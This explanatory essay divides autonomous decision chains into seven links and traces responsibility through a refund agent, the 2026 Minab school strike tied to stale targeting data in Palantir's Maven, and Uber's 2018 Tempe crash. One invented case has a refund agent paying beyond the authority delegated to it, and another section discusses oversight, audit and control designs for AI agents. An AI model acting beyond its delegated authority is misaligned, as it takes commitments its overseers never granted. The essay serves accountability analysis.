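# Decision chains in autonomous systems: from evidence to action, and who answers for each link

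## The links between evidence and action, and what responsibility means

A decision chain is the series of steps between noticing something and acting on it. People have long divided these steps among themselves. In a hospital, for example, one person reads the scan, another chooses the treatment and a third gives the injection. An autonomous system is a machine that performs some of the steps without a person directing each one. It may be a car that brakes for a cyclist, a program that scores loan applicants, or an AI agent, which is software built around a language model that can use tools such as a database or a payment system. When one of these systems causes harm, who should answer for it usually depends on which step went wrong.

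Seven links make up most of a decision chain: evidence, cognition, judgment, validation, policy, authority and action. An invented case shows what each link does.

### A refund in seven links

A customer buys a coffee grinder from an online shop for £180. Nine days after delivery, she writes that it arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for her money back. The shop has put an AI agent in charge of such claims. The software company that built the agent is its *provider*, and the shop is its *deployer*.

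*Evidence* means the records, measurements and messages that a decision starts from, together with their source and age. Here the agent starts from the order record with its price and delivery date, the customer's message and the photograph. A program that ignores the source cannot tell a photograph the customer took this morning from one she found online.

*Cognition* turns evidence into a description of the situation. The agent sees the crack, and a crushed corner of the box behind it, and describes the item as "damaged in transit". *Judgment* turns that description into a conclusion about what ought to be done, such as "the shop owes a refund". The two are easy to confuse, but the same description could equally support sending a replacement.

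*Validation* tests the evidence or the conclusion using a different method from the one that produced it. In the shop, a separate program compares the photograph with pictures from earlier claims and finds no match. Asking the agent to look again would not count, since whatever misled it the first time would probably mislead it again.

*Policy* is the set of general rules, laws and limits that determine which actions are allowed. The shop allows refunds of up to £200 within 30 days of delivery, and the claim meets both conditions. The policy doesn't determine who may approve the refund. That depends on *authority*, the right to commit to a particular action, granted by an identifiable person or body. Helen Marsh, the head of customer service, has signed a delegation that lets the agent approve refunds of up to £200. A temporary worker could know the refund policy and have no authority to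 approve refunds.

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that handle money. The design keeps a separate record of authority, which lists the named human owner, the approving body, the approval reference and the next review date. It also separates an agent's explanation of a transaction from permission for it, so the refund needs Marsh's signature however good the agent's reasons are.

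*Action* is the step that changes something in the world. The agent sends a payment instruction and £180 leaves the shop's account.

The links have a logical order, which may not match their order in time. Marsh signed her delegation months before the grinder broke, and the shop could run its photograph check before the agent reads the message. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) similarly warns that the arrows in its diagram of control chains mark handoffs of information and responsibility, and that a task need not pass through every module in turn.

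### Breaking one link at a time

Suppose the courier's first delivery attempt failed and the grinder arrived 30 days later, but the order record still shows the first date. The agent counts 39 days since delivery instead of nine and refuses the claim. It counted and applied the rule correctly, so the people whose job is to keep delivery dates current are responsible, and perhaps the courier is too, if it sent the correction late.

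If the dates are sound but the customer dropped the grinder in her own kitchen, and the agent takes the crack for transit damage, cognition has failed. The inquiry then turns to whoever chose and tested the image-reading model. That could be the provider, if it promised that the model could tell the two kinds of damage apart, or the shop, if it gave the model a task nobody had tested it on. Judgment fails when the agent describes the damage correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, suppose the courier cracked only the grinder's £12 lid and the customer asked for a new lid, but the agent refunds £180. If the shop's staff had instructed the agent to close every claim in a single message, the error began with them.

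The customer might also have copied the photograph from a stranger's claim. She then answers for lying, even if the shop's check was weak. The shop still has to find out why validation missed the copy. Perhaps the program searched only the last 90 days of claims, or it was out of service that afternoon and someone had set payments to go ahead without it. Whoever chose that setting accepted the risk for the shop.

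A policy can be wrong even when every other link works. Suppose a shop's rule gives customers 30 days to claim for goods that arrive broken, but the law gives them longer. The agent follows the rule and refuses a claim on day 34, and it will refuse later claims like it. Testing whether the agent follows the rule won't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the rule. The manager who wrote the rule is responsible, along with whoever approved it without asking a lawyer.

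A good result can conceal that an agent acted without authority. Marsh delegated refunds of up to £100 to an agent, but a technician set the agent's limit to £200. The agent then paid a customer £180 that the shop owed her. Nobody lost anything, but the agent had no authority to make the payment. The technician is responsible for the setting, and Marsh for never having checked it. If Marsh had delegated refunds without a limit, the technician would not be at fault.

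Last, the connection to the bank times out, the payment software tries again, and the customer receives £360. The other six links worked. The engineers who let one instruction run twice are responsible for the error, whether they work for the shop or for a payment company.

Most of these failures look alike to a customer or a journalist, who sees only that the agent paid or refused. That makes it easy to blame the agent, or the employee nearest to it, without looking further. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls that employee a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

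### Where the seven links come from

Engineers were dividing automation into stages well before AI agents existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A refund agent that prepares everything and waits for an employee to press "pay" is highly automated in the first three stages and manual in the last. The four stages correspond roughly to evidence, cognition, judgment and action. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide how much work to give a machine, which didn't require separate stages for validation, policy and authority. Those three matter much more for settling who answers for the outcome.

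Accounting offers a useful rule for decision chains, called separation of duties, under which no single person or program may propose, approve and carry out the same action. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher she prepared herself. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets the version that federal agencies follow. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), in effect since fiscal year 2026, directs managers to divide four duties among different people: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods. For information technology, GAO also suggests dividing the design, testing and introduction of new systems.

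The rule has two acknowledged limits. It cannot rule out collusion, and an office with too few staff has to find some other control. Both limits also apply to software. Two checks built on the same model can make the same mistake even without collusion, so validation needs a different method, and a second program may not be enough. A small shop may run one agent that does everything from reading the photograph to sending the money. An investigator can still ask about seven links in such a system, but will find no separate parts to inspect.

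There is no standard list of links, and recent papers on AI agents divide the chain differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates a model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the agent forms an intent, retrieves the relevant rules, reasons about whether they permit the action, and then proceeds, revises its plan or refers the matter to a person. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) also begins with a declared intent, but gives no weight to the agent's reasoning. It requires independent parties to attest to the facts, a deterministic program to apply the policy, and a tamper-evident audit trail to record the result.

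The last two designs differ on what an agent needs before it acts. For the refund, *Think Before You Act* would have the agent consult the rules and write down why the claim meets them, while *Governing Actions* would call for evidence such as the courier's confirmation that the parcel was crushed. The written reasoning may help a later reader, but it doesn't validate the refund, because it comes from the same agent that may have erred. The courier's confirmation does, but it takes time to get, and *Governing Actions* leaves open which actions justify that effort. A refund for a £180 grinder may well not justify it.

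Vocabulary varies too. *LERA* (2026) makes judgment a condition that no execution can bypass, and its "judgment" includes much of what the seven-link scheme calls authority. There is also an argument against dividing the chain too finely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) objects to giving each part of a company's infrastructure its own policy engine, because each engine then decides with partial context and none has access to the agent's whole plan. It proposes a single decision point, with four other layers that only enforce its decisions. The objection has merit, since a payment system that receives only "£180, under the limit" cannot detect that the same customer has made six claims this week. Separate checks are useful only if each receives enough evidence to do its job.

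### Four meanings of "responsible"

Knowing which link broke narrows the search for who should answer but does not settle it, because "responsible" has several meanings and people confuse them. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish four, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If the shop refused because of an old delivery date, a different party is responsible under each meaning.

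*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main one. The suggested test is whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The old date, the 30-day rule and the agent's refusal all pass this test. Because an outcome has many causes, finding one does little to settle who should answer for it.

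*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a job or position. For example, a clerk in the shop's returns office has to enter corrected delivery dates. The agent has the task of reading them, but Porter and colleagues hold that software can have only tasks, never moral or legal duties. They also ask whether an assignment is reasonable, which means it should be clear, suit its context, be achievable and not conflict with the person's other duties. If 400 corrections arrive in a shift and the clerk has time for 250, the assignment is not achievable.

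*Moral responsibility*, the kind that can justify blame, requires more. The person must have helped cause the outcome, been able in practice to do otherwise, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care. The overloaded clerk probably lacked the necessary control. A manager who had read her warnings about the backlog and left her workload unchanged meets every condition.

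*Legal liability* has its own tests. If the contract promised a refund, the shop is in breach and owes the customer her money, even if no one deserves blame. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and whether the harm falls within the scope of the duty. An employer may also be liable for an employee's wrong. Criminal liability usually requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind.

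On this analysis, being a cause is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but never sufficient for either. This matters in practice because investigators who fear the word "cause" learn less from accidents. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance advising people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word altogether, because readers associate it so strongly with blame.

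The scheme treats software only as a cause and a holder of tasks because, according to Porter and colleagues, AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Other philosophers point to a lack of consciousness or understanding, and no legal system treats an AI system as a person. Unless responsibility can disappear, they argue, it must trace back to people and institutions. But even if nobody can blame the machine, it does not follow that some human had enough control and knowledge to be blamed fairly. When no human did, philosophers call it a responsibility gap. Liability is easier to assign because a legislature can do so without first settling who deserves blame.

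### Accountability and the record

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Accountability and responsibility can each exist without the other. A chief executive may have to account to a regulator for refusals she never heard of, while the manager who ignored the clerk's warnings may never be questioned. Engineers often use the word in a weaker sense. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), accountability requires that people can trace actions to the components or processes that originated them and obtain evidence of how an outcome came about. Such tracing makes an explanation possible, but accountability in the first sense also requires someone to demand it.

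*The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) grants that audit logs record what happened and not who is to blame. It then argues that accountability can rest only on the storage layer, which records who committed what and when, because an agent's decision emerges from model reasoning, stored data and feedback from tools. A database can preserve the proof that a technician typed £200 where Marsh had signed for £100, but it cannot be held accountable, because nobody can question, fine or dismiss it.

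*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a process ran from evidence that lets an outsider judge whether the process was adequate. In one example, a system sends transactions with a fraud score of 0.75 or higher for review and approves one that scores 0.72. A log entry reading "approved" would satisfy a checklist. But if the transaction later proves fraudulent, an investigator needs a record of the score, the threshold, the rules the system applied and the reasons for choosing that threshold.

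Solozobov proposes recording six groups of data for every decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. Even a full record cannot show whether the person who intervened thought about the case. By Solozobov's scoring, systems that run on fixed rules can fill five of the six groups by design, while AI agents can fill none by design because their decisions are spread across several programs and companies. The scoring compares types of system in theory, using a scheme developed for fraud detection. It gives a reason to expect problems with agents' records but does not measure how bad those records are in practice.

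Four questions therefore apply at each link of any real case:

1. Who did the work: a person, a program, or a person who accepted what a program had produced?
2. Could an outsider tell this link apart from the others?
3. What record did it leave, and can someone reconstruct the step from that record without relying on the word of those involved?
4. Who answered for the result, and was it the party who should have?

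The questions are easy to answer for the doubled refund. The payment software sent the money, it ran separately from the agent, the bank statement shows two transfers, and the engineers who own that software have to fix the error. If a single agent had read the photograph, decided the claim, approved it and paid, leaving only the word "refunded" in a log, the shop would struggle to get past the second question.

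## Stale evidence: the strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning lessons. It was one of the worst American targeting errors in decades. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, although it had been a school for about ten years. The fault was similar to the one in the shop's refund case, where the agent refused a valid claim because nobody had corrected a delivery date.

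The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, but published tolls differ. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to SAN, a US news site. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, gives a total of 175 or more.

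The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although its own preliminary inquiry found that American forces probably fired the missiles. Most public knowledge of the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg's reporters produced the fullest account, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which the Los Angeles Times published in September 2026. They interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said they could share only part of what they knew. These officials know the case well, but some may want another office to be blamed.

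### The kill chain

The military calls the series of steps from finding a target to striking it the *kill chain*. Traditionally, people with different jobs perform these steps: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who turn intelligence into proposed targets), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, lists the six phases of the official US version, the joint targeting cycle:

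1. The commander sets the objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Staff develop and rank targets, confirming that each is a lawful military objective.
3. Staff analyse which weapons could achieve the desired effect.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Those forces plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the result.

Evidence, cognition and judgment belong mainly to target development, which ends in a proposal to strike. Authority belongs to the commander and action to the launch crew. US doctrine includes validation in target development rather than making it a separate phase. Officers must check that the data are current and may not simply accept a site's database label. Military lawyers also review proposed targets at each level of command.

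This separates duties well on paper, since the people who propose a target neither approve the strike nor carry it out. But if everyone after the first analyst relies on the same record, an error in it can go unnoticed at every stage.

### An old label and a stranded note

In 2013 the school building stood inside the Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two. Orenstein adds that the watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened and the asphalt had a painted sports field. The work seems to have finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows bright walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website for years.

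The naval base next door remained a lawful target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, puts it less than 100 yards from the school, so a current description of each building was essential. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still coded the school as military. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly worked out the strike coordinates from that code without checking it against recent images.

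At least one person, an intelligence analyst, had noticed the change and in 2019 recorded remarks about the site, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The Los Angeles Times account and a July 2026 CNN report both describe the note, but their agreement adds only a little confidence because both rely on unnamed officials, who may be the same people.

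The analyst had interpreted the evidence correctly and recorded the finding, but the record was kept where targeteers would not see it. If an office had the duty to pass it to them and neglected to, that office failed in its role responsibility. If no office had the duty, the fault lies with whoever kept two unconnected systems covering the same sites.

According to SAN's summary of CNN's report, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, because the military was rushing to build its target lists, and said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The old intelligence came from two databases: MIDB, which the Pentagon has used for years, and MARS, an AI-based system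 that will eventually replace it.

SAN's article opens with the claim that commanders disregarded warnings about this particular site, but the details it gives concern Iranian records more generally. The difference matters because a commander who overrode a warning about the Minab entry knowingly took a risk, while one who saw no warning relied on a bad record. Even a specific warning might have indicated only that the entry was old, not that the building was now a school.

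### Maven and the checks around it

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff plan and coordinate military operations. In the kill chain, it now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Over the past year, the Pentagon has made it central to its operations.

The Minab site went into Maven with its old label, along with many other candidates. Planners wanted the strikes to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy ranked high on Centcom's list. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day, which made sense given its label.

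In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation's aims. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the demand for so large an assault left less time to settle the list. The hours staff used to spend gave them more chances to open a recent photograph, though that time was not a formal check on the age of records. It is uncertain whether those chances would have saved the school, since a hurried planner with older software could have accepted the same label.

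The Pentagon also had staff who looked at the civilians around a target. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams for civilian harm mitigation. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings, assessing how many non-combatants are present and developing less risky ways to strike. Pete Hegseth, President Trump's defence secretary, dismantled most of these teams. Staffing fell by roughly 90% across several teams, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. ProPublica reported that officials later refilled a handful of the Centcom posts for the Iran campaign.

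Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Restoring all ten posts might therefore have changed nothing unless someone had also involved the team. The review had become routine but was never mandatory, so planners could skip it without breaking a rule.

It is unclear whether the review would have caught the error, but it might have, because a team that begins by asking who lives, works and studies near a naval base needs different evidence from a targeteer who begins with a military label. Using that evidence would have made the review real validation. The legal review could not provide such validation if it used the DIA's classification because, as Orenstein points out, a lawyer who starts from the wrong label will find nothing wrong with the target.

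Commanders approved the target, and two Tomahawks struck the school building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times. Orenstein, writing in March, counted three strikes. In that account, the head teacher moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit the prayer room. If the crews had programmed every missile in advance, nobody would have reassessed the target after the first strike. If someone did have a chance to reassess, investigators need to know what that person saw.

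### Who was supposed to notice?

Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. In the published account, the officials do not allege that the software mistook a playground for a parade ground.

In an earlier account, officials blamed people and old data. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes an internal US finding that the technology did not cause the misidentification and that the strike resulted from a common kind of human error in war. In March, officials also thought it unlikely that an AI-assisted targeting system had made the mistake. This account has some historical support. In 1999, long before Maven existed, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners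 relied on an outdated map.

Palantir defends its software on similar grounds. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The spokesperson added that no evidence showed the company's software was at fault.

All of these accounts are compatible with an old record that people failed to correct. They differ over whose job it was to notice that the record was out of date, so the dispute is about validation.

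Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information it feeds into Maven, but that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. A contract divides duties between a company and a government department, but a targeteer can't learn from it what the software checks. If no warning appears beside an entry, the software may have found nothing wrong, or it may never have checked. A user who doesn't know which is true can easily take the missing warning as approval. Researchers have studied this tendency in experiments on people who approve machine output.

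The contract therefore made the government responsible for the check, but some government staff relied on the software to do it. It is unclear why. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. Their presence may have made the distinction between provider and deployer less clear, though the officials did not offer this as an explanation.

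After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The expectation at Centcom was therefore not absurd, because such software can do at least part of the job. That does not prove Palantir owed the Pentagon this check in February. Maven could not have found the analyst's note unless someone had connected Maven to the system that held it, although a comparison with recent satellite images might have exposed the error.

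The CNN report complicates this explanation. If staff waited for a warning that never came, the check was missing, but if warnings did appear and commanders went ahead, the check worked but was overridden. Both could be true if the databases carried warnings that Maven's users did not see. Settling this would require the system logs and approval records, which are not public.

Some lawyers argue that whether AI or a human made the mistake is the wrong question. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Orenstein suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the error by making an inherited label look like fresh analysis. Evidence that some staff trusted Maven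 too much supports this, but it comes from a few unnamed officials and doesn't show how far that trust influenced the people who approved this target.

### Who can answer in law

International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building's status depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so past military use alone does not make it a target. An attacker in doubt must presume that a school is civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Orenstein treats these provisions as customary law that binds it anyway.

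What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions, so soldiers under fire can check less than planners choosing a fixed building in advance. In Minab, commercially available satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. Orenstein concludes that a target file years out of date is hard to reconcile with Article 57, and that a failure to verify would be a breach separate from the attack on a civilian building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

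The United States reads the rules more leniently and considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. The argument is then about whether it was reasonable to trust a label that was about a decade old.

The label affected more than the building's status. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) links intelligence analysis to three legal tasks: identifying military objectives, judging proportionality and taking precautions. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A planner who mistakes a school for a military building will expect few civilian deaths, so the proportionality assessment will be wrong too.

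Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that the inquiry may reveal that the Iranian authorities breached their own obligation to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The obvious concern is that they ran a school beside a naval base. Such a breach would not release the United States from its duty to verify.

A breach of these rules is not automatically a crime. Lawfare recounts that senior US officials have insisted the United States would not deliberately target a school. If true, that is a strong defence against a charge of intentionally attacking a civilian building, but not against the charge that planners failed to check. Orenstein argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not amount to a war crime.

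*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. It requires an underlying crime, so it is of little use if no subordinate committed one. A commander who knowingly approved an unlawful strike would instead be directly responsible for that approval.

Orenstein describes the test for command responsibility as knowledge of the violation, or conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets that test for civilian superiors, but for military commanders it also covers those who "should have known". Orenstein considered a case unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning about the misclassification. Orenstein's article came out in March, four months before CNN reported the warnings about old records.

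American military law may offer a more realistic route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, which can include negligence. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, but would not have to prove intent to hit a school. In Orenstein's reading, the article covers only people in uniform, not a civilian analyst, a Palantir employee or the defence secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams. The prosecutor would also have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when many people each made a small error. Several people here seem to have had enough knowledge or control to prevent the strike, even though the difficulty of singling one out can look like a responsibility gap.

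A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under a rule that goes back to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and owes compensation for violations. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead.

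Forcing a state to pay is harder. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (Sputnik, 2026) quotes an Iranian vice-president as saying that Tehran has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its article summarizes an Iranian broadcaster's report. States usually have immunity in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in war, as the International Court of Justice held in 2012 in a case between Germany and Italy. If the European suits name the United States itself, they will probably fail.

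In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further than Orenstein, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's status was more than negligence, and that the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Washington had not answered the mission's requests for information. The mission cannot bring or decide a criminal case, but courts and prosecutors can use its findings.

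The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's legal reasoning, although its author, a lawyer, considers the attack on Iran an act of aggression and believes that both sides committed war crimes.

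The finding can be challenged in at least two ways. Lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not, or cannot, direct it at a specific military objective, but here accurate missiles hit a building that planners had selected in the mistaken belief that it was military. The finding also depends on recklessness being enough for a war crime. Orenstein's reading of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, but the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that a "wilful" attack on civilians can be reckless. If recklessness is enough, the warnings that CNN's sources described become the most important evidence.

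### An inquiry without a public report

Centcom carried out the strike and also started the inquiry into it, although the Pentagon later moved the inquiry to a higher level. Centcom's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the full investigation in March and promised Congress transparency in May. UN officials have called for an independent investigation.

People involved have said for months that the investigation is nearly complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation was still under way. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon appears not to have released the report, and there is no sign that it has disciplined anyone.

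Congress has some ways to force an explanation. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House committee's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House wording is weak because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

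Hegseth has also faced an impeachment attempt, partly over his cuts to civilian protection. The House voted 211 to 204 in November to send the articles to committee, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Tehran Times, a partisan Iranian newspaper. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so impeachment may come up again.

### The demand for meaningful human control

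Many governments and humanitarian organisations want rules that keep people in control of weapons that can choose their own targets. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The strike on Minab is a hard test for that demand because human commanders approved the target and human crews launched the missiles. A rule that required only human approval before an attack would have allowed the strike.

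Supporters of the demand can reply that a person's approval is meaningful only if they have accurate information, enough time and a real chance to refuse. By that standard, control at Minab failed well before the launch, when nobody updated the database and planners left out the civilian-harm review. Rules on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover those steps, but the duty to verify a target already does, whatever software the planners use. Orenstein insists that they cannot delegate that duty to an algorithm.

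US policy on human judgment mainly concerns the weapons themselves. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, it also requires senior officials to review weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Planning software that proposes targets for people to approve is not a weapon of that kind.

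In Geneva in November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations on one. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

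Meaningful control of the Minab strike would have required a target file showing when someone had last checked the building, ideally with a recent photograph. If CNN's sources are right, though, some commanders knew they were working from old records and chose to act quickly anyway.

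## A pedestrian the car could not classify: Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9.58 on the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed by an automated test vehicle. The planners who chose the school at Minab relied on a record that was years out of date, whereas Uber's car had measurements of Herzberg that were a fraction of a second old. Its software still never identified her as a person crossing the road.

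Uber's car was a prototype, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The public record is far more complete than the one for Minab because Uber gave the car's data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software computed at each moment.

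### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left. Radar detected her first, and every later label came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software labelled unknown objects "other".

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her to be | Path it predicted for her | What the car did |
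|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Standing still, or along the left lane | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Kept its speed |
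| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right while slowing gently for a planned turn |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Could no longer steer around her; held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
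| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Returned control when Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car was doing 39 mph when it struck her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The label determined the object's goal. The software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane, but an "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but whenever her label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions that showed this and treated her as a new object.

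Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software sometimes kept the same label long enough to use some of the pedestrian's tracking history. Each time, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. With so little history, the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow lanes seems to have determined the prediction.

Even if the software had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect people in the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained operators with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians.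 The divider also had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs beside it forbade crossing.

The system reported no sensor faults. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Uber ran the test itself, on software it had revised after the crash, so the result does not show how the new version would handle another unfamiliar case. It does suggest that the sensors had collected enough data and that the failure was in how the software interpreted it.

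### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called *action suppression*, holding back hard braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

Uber wanted to avoid false alarms because a prototype that brakes hard for hazards that do not exist can cause crashes. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times. The NTSB accepted that a pause might make technical sense in a developing system, but it objected to combining the pause with a second rule.

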